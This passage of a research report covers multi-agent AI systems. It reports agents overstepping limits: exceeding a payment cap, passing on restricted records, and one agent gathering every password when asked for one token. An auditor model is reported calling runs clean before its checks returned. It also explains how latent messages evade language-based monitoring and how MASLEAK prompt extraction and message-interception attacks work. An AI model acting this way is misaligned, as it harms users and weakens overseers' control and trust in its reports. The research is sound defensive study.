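Debate, one of the group designs that Tran and Kiela tested, produces a long transcript. In *Latent Agents*, Yi, Mueller and Lee (2026) train a single model to replace the debating agents. The model first learns from debate transcripts to take turns, criticize and revise. Reinforcement learning with changing rewards and length limits then teaches it to reach an answer with much less written debate.

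According to DAIR's summary of *Latent Agents*, the resulting model equals or beats explicit debate with up to 93% fewer tokens. That figure is relative to a debate in which every participant writes out every round, so it doesn't apply to someone who already uses a single agent.

After this training, there are no messages between agents to log. Some trace of the debaters remains inside the model, according to PaperNotes' *Latent Agents*, a page of notes on the paper. Yi and colleagues used activation steering, which alters a model's internal states in chosen directions, and found separate, controllable patterns that correspond to different agents. A developer with the weights might be able to strengthen or weaken one debater this way, but would still be far from able to read what that debater contributed.

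### Shared models and open weights

In LatentMAS, an agent can use another's cache only if their layers have the same shape, and Zou and colleagues ran every agent on a copy of the same model. They suggest that a trained adapter could connect different models. The newer *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) still uses four copies of one model. Interlat can connect different models. A Llama receiver trained on the hidden states of a Qwen sender succeeded in 71.0% of seen tasks and 71.4% of unseen tasks, slightly better than with a Llama sender.

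Both systems need access to the model's internal states. Developers have that access with open-weight models, but not with Claude or GPT models that they call over the internet. The providers of those models could use latent communication themselves.

A cache is also much larger than a message. In a hypothetical model with 40 layers that stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per layer for each token, every token adds about 164 kilobytes. A 5,000-token context would take up about 820 megabytes, while the same text would fit in about 20 kilobytes. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) compresses the cache before one agent passes it to the next. Without compression, sending caches between distant computers could take up much of the time that the agents save by not writing text.

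The evidence for all these methods comes from research prototypes, and Du and colleagues describe theirs as a feasibility study. None of it shows latent communication being used in a commercial product. The messages between agents that providers document, such as those in Anthropic's Managed Agents, are text. Even the instructions that Codex encrypts are first written in ordinary language.

### Turning states back into text

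A run record from LatentMAS would contain the question, the agents' standing instructions and whatever the last agent wrote, which can be long. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the last agent in the sequential design wrote 8,953 tokens on average with the 8-billion-parameter model. But the record would contain no plan, critique or refined plan. In the invented run of 9,500 tokens described earlier, replacing the subagents' reasoning and all the inter-agent messages with internal states would leave only the lead agent's own reasoning and answer readable, a total of 2,000 tokens.

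Unlike encryption, which leaves the provider with a readable version, latent communication leaves nobody with one, so the provider's own investigators would be no better off than a customer. The full-length version of Interlat is an exception because its sender also writes a plan in words, which the software could save. The compressed version has no such plan. Even a saved plan would be an incomplete record, since the receiver might use information in the states that the words leave out.

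Zou and colleagues offer a partial remedy called debug mode. Each agent produces its latent states as usual and also writes a text response from the same starting point, but the next agent receives only the states. The text is therefore a parallel account of the agent's work rather than a decoding of those states.

One of their examples shows how such an account can help trace an error. A toy car costs $4, an action figure costs $5, and a doll costs as much as three action figures. Five cars, three figures and one doll cost $50 in total. LatentMAS answered $54, because the last agent had added the price of a car to the doll. The refiner's debug text contains the same mistake, as does the critic's earlier text. The critic's text also includes an objection that the plan neglects the doll, although the planner's debug text mentions it. Either the critic misread the planner's states or the states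 never included that step. If the agents had exchanged text, a developer could read the plan to find out which.

To test debug mode, Zou and colleagues examined 100 GSM8K runs of the 14-billion-parameter model, 80 with correct final answers and 20 with wrong ones. The debug text was correct in 77 of the 80 and contained errors in 18 of the 20. This agreement is weaker evidence for debug mode than it seems, because the same model is likely to go wrong on the same hard question in both versions. The test also measured whether the text was correct, not whether it matched the content of the states.

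Wrong answers would be rarer in ordinary use than in the test. If LatentMAS answers 95.2% of such questions correctly, 1,000 runs would include 48 wrong answers. At the rates in the test, the debug text would contain errors in about 43 of the 48 runs with wrong answers and in 36 of the 952 with correct ones. So only about 55% of the runs with faulty debug text would have a wrong answer, and someone would have to judge every text to find the faulty ones. Writing the debug text would also use tokens and time that LatentMAS is meant to save.

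Du and colleagues examined the states more directly. They plotted Interlat's messages, found that those from similar tasks cluster together, and converted states into probabilities for the next token. Such methods may reveal a message's general subject, but neither team measured how accurately anyone could recover the whole message in words. Du and colleagues acknowledge that unreadable messages make monitoring and failure analysis harder, and that agents could use them to bypass safety mechanisms that work on language.

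### Deciding with and without written reasoning

Readable reasoning can have a drawback even with only one agent. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a model that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to stay silent or speak, for example to correct a factual error. The conversations were synthetic, and most moments called for silence.

They used Qwen3-8B, which can either reason in text before deciding or give its decision at once. Without extra training, it needed the reasoning. When it decided at once, it spoke at almost every opportunity. Mendi and Bent then trained a version to make the decision directly, and it did better than the original model did with reasoning. Working back from the error rates they report for 400 test cases gives these counts:

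| | Trained to decide directly | Original model, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke when it should have | 35 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| Spoke when it should have stayed silent | 100 of 362 | 84 of 362 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.620 | 0.536 |

F1 scores each of the two decisions on a scale from 0 to 1, by the formula

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two, so the rare moments for speaking count as much as the common moments for silence. The directly trained version was better mainly because it missed 3 chances to speak, where the reasoning version missed 22.

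The comparison is uneven because only one of the two versions was trained for the task. Mendi and Bent tried to correct this by training the reasoning version too. Reinforcement learning gave scores of 0.520 and 0.549, which they couldn't distinguish from the original 0.536. One reason they give is the training method, which samples eight attempts at a decision and rewards those that do better than the rest. If all eight make the same mistake, there is no better attempt to reward. A different method might do better, so the result doesn't establish that readable reasoning must lead to worse decisions. The trained version also lost much of its ability to reason usefully in text. When Mendi and Bent made it reason before deciding, its score dropped to 0.367.

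The reasoning did contribute something to the original model's decisions. Before the model began to reason, a simple classifier using its hidden states could predict the decision only slightly better than one using just the conversation. By the end of the reasoning, the prediction was nearly perfect. Mendi and Bent also cut the reasoning short and filled the gap with neutral text. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved the decisions back towards the originals by a modest but reliable amount. An auditor who read the reasoning would therefore learn only part of why the model spoke.

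Results on other tasks are more mixed. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested models on risky choices, asking for no explanation, a single sentence or a full mathematical explanation. Four of the seven reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose much the same way under all three conditions. Two others changed their choices significantly when asked for the mathematical explanation, but not when asked for the short one.

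## Leaks and manipulation along a chain of agents

Agents work from each other's messages, so a confidential figure or an attacker's instruction in one message can end up in the final answer. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured how often agents leak or distort information in ordinary office work, without any prompt injection. Two studies from 2025 measured what an attacker can do.

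### Five simulated workflows

Ma and colleagues built five simulated company workflows, each with a rule that can fail even when every agent's actions look reasonable from its own position.

| Workflow | Rule | Failure | Runs with the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer compensation | A customer gets at most $40 a quarter | Several agents' payments, each within its own $20 limit, exceed $40 | 47 of 60 |
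| Outage report | The official cause follows the evidence | The report blames a supplier because a vice-president did | 24 of 120 |
| Discount request | The customer hears the true status of the request | The email misstates whether the company approved the discount or submitted it for approval | 38 of 150 |
| Restricted records | Employees see only the fields they have permission for | Restricted information reaches the employee | 70 of 90 |
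| Contract review | The contract goes to the reviewer who can read company policy | It goes to someone else | 149 of 240 |

These failures are "seeded" only in that the researchers arranged the opportunity for each one and supplied the facts needed to recognize it. The agents still decided what to do. The researchers ran each workflow with ten models from companies such as OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI. The failure occurred with all ten models in four workflows and with six in the outage workflow. No model was the safest in all five.

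In one compensation run, three payments of $15, $20 and $5 had already used up the $40 cap. The billing agent looked up that total and paid another $10, then the service-recovery agent saw the new total of $50 and paid $15. In 33 of the 48 runs that exceeded the cap, the agent that first went over it could already see the earlier total, but only one agent mentioned the cap. Few of the agents had searched the handbook that contained the rule, so seeing one another's actions did little to help them follow it.

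For each run, Ma and colleagues recorded separately whether something went wrong partway, whether another agent stopped it, whether it reached the final result, and whether the task still got done. A violation counted as an interaction failure only if the record showed how an exchange between agents contributed to it, so one agent exceeding its own limit would not count. Programs determined the outcome where possible, for example from the payment ledger, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged the remaining cases and had to quote the record.

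### Why the assistant passed restricted data on

In the restricted-records workflow, an employee asks an assistant agent a legitimate planning question. The assistant can only search a public directory, so it passes the question to a specialist agent for HR, finance or security, which can open the full record. The specialist replies to the assistant, which then answers the employee.

The specialist disclosed restricted information in 73 of the 90 runs, and the information reached the employee in 70 of those 73. In one run, an employee, Alex, asked about a project's third-quarter budget. Alex had permission to see six facts, such as the project's owner and its public budget status. The finance specialist added four restricted facts, including a supplier's sealed bid of $2,437,910, and the assistant passed them on. The assistant stopped only three disclosures, all from one model in one of the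 three departments.

An extra agent can filter a reply only if it has information about what the reader may see and treats checking as part of its task. The specialist's reply came without a list of permissions, and the restricted facts were relevant to the question, so the assistant treated them as part of a good answer. The specialist's instructions were to trust the assistant and answer completely, and the request didn't include the employee's permissions either. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide permissions uses them on behalf of someone who has few.

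The specialist could send a question back, and the reply would have included the employee's identity and permissions. Specialists sent questions in six runs, but only after opening the record, and they asked about business details such as which fiscal year applied. The tool's description mentioned only sending a question to the other agent, so these results may reflect how the researchers labelled the tool more than how careful the models were.

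Specialists withheld some information. In the 30 HR runs, no employee learned a colleague's salary, but performance ratings reached employees in 21. The models apparently relied on how sensitive a topic seemed, which is a poor substitute for checking permissions.

The HR runs also show a drawback of making agents' work visible. The specialist's tool returned the whole record, including salary. If the employee had been able to read the tool's results, the salaries would also have leaked, as would the information that the assistant stopped from being disclosed. Showing a user the view of a run that suits an auditor could therefore cause a data breach.

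Searching answers for confidential strings would have missed most of the leaks. Ma and colleagues planted unique markers in the restricted fields, and an exact search found them in 32 final answers, whereas the judge found 70 disclosures. Agents often paraphrased, for example by turning a restricted forecast into "18% unfavorable variance". A search for telltale phrases found 64 disclosures, but someone had to list those phrases in advance.

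The researchers chose these settings to be vulnerable, so 70 out of 90 is not an estimate for real companies. A tool that returned only the permitted fields would have prevented most of the leaks, whatever the assistant did. The researchers' own fix attaches the employee's identity and permitted fields to every request and rejects requests without them. In 20 new runs with this fix, no restricted information reached the employee.

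That result is encouraging but probably slightly too favorable. The new runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the ten models in the original test of this workflow, and a run counted as useful if the answer contained at least one relevant keyword. In one run, the software rejected three incomplete requests to the specialist, and the assistant answered from the public directory instead.

### Lost caveats in a discount request

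The discount workflow starts with a meeting where a finance manager is personally inclined to support an 18% discount. Only a pricing committee can approve it, and nobody has asked the committee. Agents then turn the meeting into a summary, a customer record, a sales forecast and an email.

The agents dropped the manager's hedge in 137 of 146 first summaries, while errors about the scope of the discount stayed at or below 3.3% at every step. The customer record then made matters worse, because its status field had four values, none of which meant that one manager liked the idea. A wrong decision status most often first appeared in this record. Adding fields about the approver did not help. With them, 12 of 30 runs ended with a false email, compared with 9 of 30 without them. When the customer record and the summary disagreed, the agent that combined them chose the more definite version in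 41 of 50 cases and never pointed out the conflict.

In 60 of the 96 runs where the status went wrong somewhere, other agents stopped the error before it affected the customer. The sales agent, which had to decide whether to send the email, stopped 35 of those. In the restricted-records workflow, the assistant stopped 3 of 73. The workflows differ too much for a fair comparison, but the gap suggests that agents filter material better when they have to decide something about it than when they only have to pass it on.

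### An auditor that reads the whole run

Ma and colleagues also tested whether a model could find such failures afterwards. They gave an auditor agent the records of 100 runs. The records included the messages, tool calls, results and company policies, but not the labels showing what each run tested. The failure that the workflow was designed to provoke had occurred in 44 of the runs.

The auditor followed a structured procedure. For every finding, it had to name the exchange where the rule failed, the first wrong step, the path from there and the consequence. It had to support these with step numbers and exact quotations, which a program checked against the record. GPT-5.6 Sol found all 44 failures with this procedure, and the program could trace 80 of its 81 findings to the steps they cited. With a short free-text prompt, the same model produced 87 findings, of which 42 were traceable.

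The procedure made checking easier but didn't improve detection, since the free-text auditor also reported a risk in all 44 runs. (The automatic count missed one because of an unusual heading.) Checking was easier partly because of the format. The free-text reports often quoted the record, but 55 of the 100 gave no step numbers. A person could still have searched for the quotations, though this would be tedious in a long run.

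A traceable finding can also be wrong, since the program only confirms that the quoted step exists. The auditor filed findings on 33 of the 56 runs without the target failure. Some of these findings identified real problems of another kind. In one run, the assistant falsely told an employee that HR had confirmed a colleague's move to another team. Anyone interested only in the target failure would have had to look through findings on 77 runs to identify the 44 that had it.

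The choice of auditing model made a large difference in one case.

| Auditor | Target failures found | Other runs with findings | Traceable findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 of 44 | 33 of 56 | 80 of 81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 of 44 | 28 of 56 | 83 of 85 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 of 44 | 22 of 56 | 70 of 73 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 18 of 44 | 10 of 56 | 21 of 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, free text | 43 of 44 | 42 of 56 | 42 of 87 |

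Grok did poorly because it issued commands to inspect the record, waited less than a second, and declared the run clean before the output arrived. The researchers could tell because they had a log of Grok's tool calls. Its reports alone would have looked much like those from a careful audit that found nothing. DeepSeek's perfect score matters because GPT-5.6 Sol had judged some of the outcomes it was later asked to find, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score could partly reflect agreement with its own earlier judgments.

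The auditor read about 357,000 input tokens per run when given only the full record. Adding an index of the workflow's structure reduced this by 21.9%, to about 279,000, and cut the average time from 655 to 482 seconds. The index listed who had contacted whom, when and at which step, but didn't summarize the content. The auditor still found all 44 failures, but it used the index to decide which parts of the full record to open, so the result doesn't show that someone could find these failures from structure alone. Anthropic described something closer to that when it said its engineers monitored interaction patterns without reading conversations.

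The auditor also examined 100 logs from a public collection covering seven other multi-agent systems. It filed 29 findings, all traceable, but Ma and colleagues did not score them against the collection's own labels. In one finding, an agent with wider access received a request for an access token to a single service and instead looked up every account's password, bringing nine passwords into the run. A later step obtained the right token, but the passwords stayed in the log, so showing the log for transparency would also expose them.

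### Extracting a system's design through its answers

An attacker can exploit the same tendency to pass things on. Language models cannot reliably separate instructions from information, so if one agent repeats an injected instruction in its report, the agent that reads the report may follow it too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, used this to copy the design of a multi-agent product. They targeted each agent's instructions and tools, the number of agents and the connections between them. This design belongs to the product's developer and is separate from the model provider's hidden chain of thought.

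The attacker in their study is an ordinary customer who knows roughly what the product does, sends it requests and sees only the final answer. The agents are isolated too, since each one sees only the output of those directly before it. The attack, called MASLEAK, borrows from computer worms. A single request tries to make every agent disclose its own configuration, carry forward what earlier agents disclosed, and keep its output in the expected format. For any one agent,

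*P*(success) = *P*(request reaches the agent) × *P*(agent discloses) × *P*(disclosure survives to the final answer)

Older attacks, designed for single agents, concentrate on the middle factor. The best one that Wang and colleagues adapted had an overall score of 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.743 for MASLEAK.

They tested it on 810 synthetic systems for software, finance and medicine, each with three to six agents. It typically took fewer than ten requests per system.

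| Model in the agents | Similarity to the real system prompts | System prompts recovered word for word | Tools identified | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.853 | 72% | 57% | 0.818 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.775 | 60% | 71% | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.723 | 52% | 44% | 0.725 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.728 | 57% | 35% | 0.696 |

The attack was best at counting the agents, scoring at least 0.944 for every model. The paper's headline figure is an 87% success rate for system prompts (the standing instructions that define each agent's role) and task instructions. This matches the average of two similarity scores for GPT-4o, but the same average over all four models is 79%. Similarity is also a lenient measure, because a close paraphrase scores well. The share recovered word for word is lower, but still high enough that a competitor could often copy the original.

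Wang and colleagues also report successful extraction from applications on Coze and CrewAI, two platforms for building agents. The models tested are from 2024, and providers have since trained newer ones to resist some kinds of extraction. But the paper's finding that developers can't rely on intermediate agents to stop a secret from reaching the customer is likely to hold.

### Altering one agent's messages

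*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can read and change the messages that one chosen agent receives. This might be possible if agents run on different servers and communicate over an insecure network. The attacker can't alter the agents, their tools or any other messages, and doesn't know how the system is arranged.

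A language model carries out the attack by reading each intercepted message, judging whether its previous instruction brought it closer to the goal, and writing a new one suited to the victim's role. One goal was to make the system refuse every request, and another was to make it produce a specific output, either a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question or a program with an extra function that scans the names of the user's files.

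All the agents ran on GPT-4o by default. The table shows success rates for four ways of connecting the agents in AutoGen, a common framework for building multi-agent systems.

| Connections | Wrong biology answer | Extra function in a program | Refusal of biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, each agent passing work to the next | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Tree | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Every agent connected to every other | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
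| Random | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |

Discussion among agents helped protect against wrong answers, presumably because another agent could see the error. It gave almost no protection when the attack added an unrequested function to a program that otherwise still worked. The attacker's position also mattered. When all agents were connected, intercepting messages to the last of three speakers raised the attack's success rate in producing wrong biology answers from 43.9% to 95.3%.

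He and colleagues then attacked two existing systems that imitate software companies. In MetaGPT, a chain with no step for catching errors, they got the extra function into the program in at least 75% of cases, whichever agent they targeted. In ChatDev, they never succeeded when they intercepted messages to the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer, but they succeeded in 45% to 69% of cases with the chief technology officer and the programmer. ChatDev sets a goal and an expected output for each phase, which left the chief executive and the chief product officer little room to pass on anything about code.

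### What an attacker gains from seeing more

Hiding the agents' messages from customers doesn't stop MASLEAK, which works without them. Showing the messages would make the attack easier, because a disclosure would no longer have to reach the final answer. If each factor in the formula were 90%, for example, the chance of success would rise from 73% to 81%. Showing messages to anonymous customers therefore adds a real risk, but a modest one compared with what the attack already achieves when the messages are hidden.

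The interception attack depends on changing intermediate messages as well as reading them, and a customer with a read-only log can't change them. Digital signatures, mentioned earlier as an alternative to Codex's encryption, would expose any changes. Storing a copy of each message at both ends would also expose them, because an investigator could compare what one agent sent with what the other received. He and colleagues did not test an attacker who could change messages without reading them, so it is unclear how much of the attack's success came from reading them.

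*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) warns that visible reasoning also helps with social engineering, which means manipulating someone into granting access or approval. This is plausible. If a refund agent's reasoning mentions that it makes exceptions for customers who threaten to leave, a customer who reads it can make that threat to get an exception.

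But they did not test it. Their paper, a submission to the American standards agency NIST, is a catalogue of threats. They used generative AI to draft about 1,700 candidate threats from descriptions of multi-agent systems, and a certified specialist reviewed them for plausibility. They then scored 16 security frameworks on how well each covers the resulting 193 threats. They did not attack any systems, so a threat's inclusion in the catalogue is not evidence of how often it would work.

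The outage and interception experiments show that agents respond to pressure, but neither varied how much of the agents' reasoning the person applying it could see. In the outage workflow, reviewers blamed the wrong party in 24 of 120 runs when the false claim came from a vice-president with power over them, and in 2 of 120 when it came from an intern. The vice-president influenced reviewers mostly by discouraging them from investigating. In that condition 26 reviewers opened no evidence, compared with 3 in the intern's, and all 26 reached a wrong conclusion. In the interception study, a more persuasive attacker raised the rate of wrong biology answers from 13.6% to 43.9%. To test directly whether seeing the reasoning helps attackers, an experiment could give one group only the answers and another group the reasoning as well, then compare how often each succeeds.

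The same catalogue lists several threats that come from showing too little. An approval button labelled "Update customer record" can hide a direct change to a production database. When a task passes between agents, one screen may show three tools and another four, while no screen shows the whole sequence of eleven. Together, the entries by Nguyen and colleagues support choosing carefully what each audience sees, but they are a weak argument for hiding the agents' work in general.

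### Identifying authors without a log

Investigators may not have a run record, because someone has deleted it or the company that holds it refuses to share it. Implicit execution tracing is a research method for working out from the text alone which agent wrote which part. As each agent writes, the software uses that agent's secret key to slightly change its word choices. A reader wouldn't notice the pattern, but someone with the keys can check a passage for each agent's pattern and estimate where one agent's writing stops and another's begins.

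Longer passages are easier to attribute to an agent. As a simplified example, suppose an agent's key marks half of all tokens as favoured at each step, and the agent picks a favoured one 65% of the time. A 200-token passage by that agent would contain about 130 of its favoured tokens, while another agent's would contain about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. In a 10-token passage, the expected counts are 6.5 and 5, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so chance can easily hide the difference.

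The method's reported accuracy is 0.912 to 0.949, or about 5 to 9 wrong attributions in every 100. If that rate applied independently to five passages in one report, all five attributions would be right 63% to 77% of the time. This would be useful for deciding where to look first, but it is weak evidence for blaming a particular agent or the company that supplied it. The marks must also be added while the model is choosing its tokens, so a developer who uses a closed model over the internet would depend on the provider to add them and share the keys.

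Marks of this kind identify the agent that wrote the text, which may not be the agent that supplied the information. In the contract workflow, the reviewer's identity reached the approving agent in only 9 of 240 runs, because a coordinating agent rewrote each review as a short summary using a template with no place for the reviewer's name. The marks in that summary would identify the coordinating agent, so the approver would still not know whether a lawyer or a generalist had read the contract.

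## What people do with visible reasoning: user trials and interviews

A record that names the reviewer helps an approver only if the approver reads it and draws the right conclusion. People who argue for visible reasoning often assume this will happen, and they tend to merge three outcomes that researchers can measure separately. Users may feel better informed, they may rely on the system to the right degree (accepting its answers where it is dependable and checking or ignoring them where it isn't), and they may catch particular errors. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, an accountant who knows that an assistant is bad at tax questions can stop asking it about tax without being able to find the mistake in any one answer.

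### Ten problems and 559 people

The most direct evidence comes from a trial with a single assistant rather than a multi-agent system. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) registered their hypotheses and sample size in advance, then gave 559 people in the United States ten logical-reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. One problem asks which of five statements most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common.

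Each participant worked next to a chat window and had to consult the assistant at least once per problem. One group saw only the assistant's answer. A second group saw the full chain of thought first and could then press a button to see the answer. The last group saw a short reasoning summary together with the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the assistant was right five times out of ten, so someone who copied every answer would score 5.

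| Average per participant | Answer only | Full reasoning first | Summary with answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Confidence in each answer (0 to 100) | 80.7 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |
| Trust in the assistant (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Interest and enjoyment (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

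The summary group scored no better than the group that saw only answers, although the researchers had predicted that seeing any reasoning would raise scores. Both groups used GPT-5, so this is the cleaner comparison. Based on the published standard deviations, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.3 of a problem. A summary could have helped by up to a quarter of a problem on average, but a larger benefit is unlikely.

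The full-reasoning group solved about 0.7 fewer problems than the others. It's less clear why, because this version of the assistant also ran on a different model. GPT-5's chain of thought is hidden, so the researchers used the open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The two models did equally well on the ten problems, but gpt-oss-20b may have written less helpful reasoning or handled follow-up questions worse. Another difference was the button, which let participants decide not to look at the answer.

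All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. The full-reasoning group overestimated its score the most, but only because it had solved fewer than the others.

Participants also rated their confidence after every problem. To score these ratings, let *c* be the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *y* be 1 if the participant's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The Brier score is then

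average of (*c* − *y*)²

Someone who left the slider in the middle for every problem would score 0.25, which is better than the average in any of the groups. Participants were slightly more confident when they were right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same participant, the right answer had the higher confidence rating 56% to 59% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. The form of the reasoning made no significant difference to this percentage.

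### Trust and over-reliance

Both groups that saw reasoning trusted the assistant more and enjoyed using it more than the answer-only group did. After reading the reasoning, they rated their confidence in its answers at an average of 77 and 78 out of 100, although it was right only half the time. The researchers didn't ask the answer-only group this question, so the ratings don't show whether the reasoning caused this overconfidence.

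According to Fernandes and colleagues, Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that even explanations with no real content can influence trust, and Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that explanations can anchor people to a model's conclusion when it is wrong. A well-written chain of thought could plausibly encourage this kind of over-reliance whether or not its argument is sound.

Fernandes and colleagues examined how seeing the reasoning might lead people to overestimate themselves. In their statistical model, enjoyment explained part of the effect, and trust added nothing significant after they accounted for enjoyment. They suggest that people treat a pleasant, fluent exchange as a sign that they are doing well. The estimated effect is small, about a seventh of a problem. Participants also filled in the enjoyment questionnaire after finishing, so those who believed they had done well may have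 rated the assistant more favourably for that reason.

The scores alone don't reveal how well people relied on the assistant. Let *k* be the share of its right answers that participants kept, and *r* the share of its wrong answers that they replaced with right ones. Assuming that it gave everyone the answers it had given in the researchers' own tests,

score = 5*k* + 5*r*

The answer-only group's score of 6.18 could come from people who kept every right answer and corrected 24% of the wrong ones, or from more sceptical people who kept 80% of the right answers and corrected 44% of the wrong ones. The more sceptical people would catch nearly twice as many errors for the same score. They would be better reviewers of an agent that handles payments, for instance, where a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary check.

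The participants' comments suggest that they used the reasoning in very different ways. About 35% of the full-reasoning group and 28% of the summary group described using the assistant as their main source of answers. About 21% of the full-reasoning group and 29% of the summary group worked out their own answer first and compared it with the assistant's. Another 10% of the full-reasoning group found the reasoning a burden, and some of them asked the assistant to shorten it.

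Fernandes and colleagues recommend that interfaces ask for the user's own reasoning before showing the model's. The advice is sensible, since the people who compared answers were already doing something like this, but the trial didn't test it. Participants in the full-reasoning group could decide for themselves before seeing the model's answer, but only after reading its argument.

It would also be unwise to rely on people's own reports of how carefully they check. Participants who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking more when working with AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more. The correlation was only 0.18, but a questionnaire that could identify good reviewers would show the opposite pattern.

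Studies that measure only impressions can't detect these problems. In *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), 20 active job seekers tried a multi-agent recruitment system that explained hiring decisions, and found it more trustworthy and fair than traditional methods. They may have been right, but we can't tell from their impressions whether they would have spotted a false explanation.

Long reasoning may also be poorly suited to human readers. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated raw chains of thought from DeepSeek R1 as the hardest to predict and understand, and as the most frustrating. They found summaries and explanations written afterwards easier. Yet training on the raw chains produced the most accurate models. If this holds more widely, a provider that publishes full reasoning gives ordinary readers the least usable version, which is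 also the one competitors can best use to train their own models.

### How much of several agents' work to show

The LSAT problems were self-contained, so everything a participant needed to check an answer was already on the screen. In a multi-agent system, much of the evidence is in searches, files and messages that the user hasn't seen. Readers can learn things from a list of the pages an agent opened that they couldn't work out by thinking carefully about the answer. The trial is therefore good evidence against expecting much from a single model's written argument, but weak evidence about showing tool calls and sources.

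Pareek, Govers, Kollerup and colleagues asked participants to try five versions of a multi-agent interface, each with a different combination of features for showing the agents' work. Participants used the interfaces to look for information and solve logic problems. The researchers compared how people interpreted what they saw, what they took as signs that the system was trustworthy, and whether they thought the extra detail was worth the effort.

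No single version had the right amount of detail for everyone. Pareek and colleagues describe a "Goldilocks" level of detail that depended on the task, the interface, the user's expertise and how inclined the user was to trust AI, and that changed as people worked. If a provider sets one default for all customers, some will see too much detail and others too little. A setting that users choose once may stop suiting them when they change tasks.

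This study was qualitative, and what people prefer may not be what helps them. Someone who trusts AI easily might be content with a short summary but need to look at the evidence. An expert might ask for more detail but know enough to catch the error without it. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the agents' work and counting how many errors users catch, and how many correct results they wrongly reject, with each version of the interface.

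Drawing on earlier studies, *From Review to Reuse* (2026) warns that showing more of an agent's execution can make its behaviour harder to understand. It favours an overview of the whole process from which users can open individual steps. This fits the finding that needs vary, because users can decide how far to look. But they have to suspect something before they have a reason to open a step. In the restricted-records runs described earlier, an overview would have shown an assistant asking a finance specialist a reasonable question and getting a reply, which would not have prompted anyone to look further.

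### Thirteen builders at one company

The people who build multi-agent systems don't agree on what they should make visible. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had each built a working multi-agent tool or a prototype. Eight had technical jobs, such as software development, and five had others, such as product management and design. They used "transparency" to mean at least these things:

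| Meaning | What the builders wanted | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | A clear statement of what the system can't do | Users |
| Debugging | What each agent is working on and what it knows at each moment | Developers |
| Tracing after a failure | What agents fetched, which tools they chose, and what they told each other | Developers and auditors |
| Visual display | A group chat or a diagram of how agents pass on work | Users and developers |
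| Reproducibility | Open code and models, with everything needed to repeat a result | Other developers |
| Compliance | Where an answer and its data came from, and what the model's training data contained | Auditors and regulators |
| Evaluation | Measures of bias and factual accuracy | Users and experts |
| Trust | A high-level summary, or proof that the system works | Users |

Several of these don't involve intermediate reasoning. A company could publish its system's limits, accuracy and training data without showing any chains of thought. Users who saw every chain of thought might still not know what the system is bad at. One builder complained that companies list everything a product can do but very rarely what it can't. For someone deciding how far to rely on a system, a list of what it can't do may well be more useful than the record of one run.

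The builders wanted full records for themselves because a failure can start anywhere in a chain of agents. One wanted to know what information an agent had each time it made a decision, since "that's where some corruption could happen". Developers who objected to Codex's encrypted instructions had lost part of this information. But even specialists find a full record hard to follow. Another builder said the agents talk so much that it is hard to keep track, and wanted a way to jump to the relevant part of the conversation.

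Some builders thought a summary would be enough for end users, and one considered it too early to show them the inner workings at all. The summary was meant to build trust by explaining how the system works, including its strengths and weaknesses. The trial by Fernandes and colleagues suggests that reasoning summaries do build trust, but the assistant in that trial was wrong half the time, and people solved no more problems with the summaries than without them. A summary that also states the system's weaknesses might do better, but the trial did not test one.

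The division between developers and users is also becoming less clear. For *XAgen*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 practitioners and found that existing debugging tools did not meet the needs of users, who now include people with little technical background building their own agent workflows. These people need to find faults as developers do, but may not be able to read a developer's log. *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025) calls for several layers of detail and ways to trace what passes between agents.

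#### The catch-22

One builder described transparency as a catch-22. The builder thought it was essential for businesses to trust multi-agent systems and depend on them. But potential customers first want proof that a system works, and ask about transparency only once they rely on it. Builders therefore have little reason to invest in transparency early, although customers will need it later.

A company can escape this circle by testing its system, which can prove that it works without explaining how. The lack of an explanation becomes a problem when the system fails. Another builder observed that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong, and by then it's too late to record the run that failed. Basic logging from the start would avoid this, and is cheaper than designing explanations for users who may never come. Naik and colleagues similarly suggest providing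 some transparency from the start and investigating failures when they happen.

#### What the interviews can support

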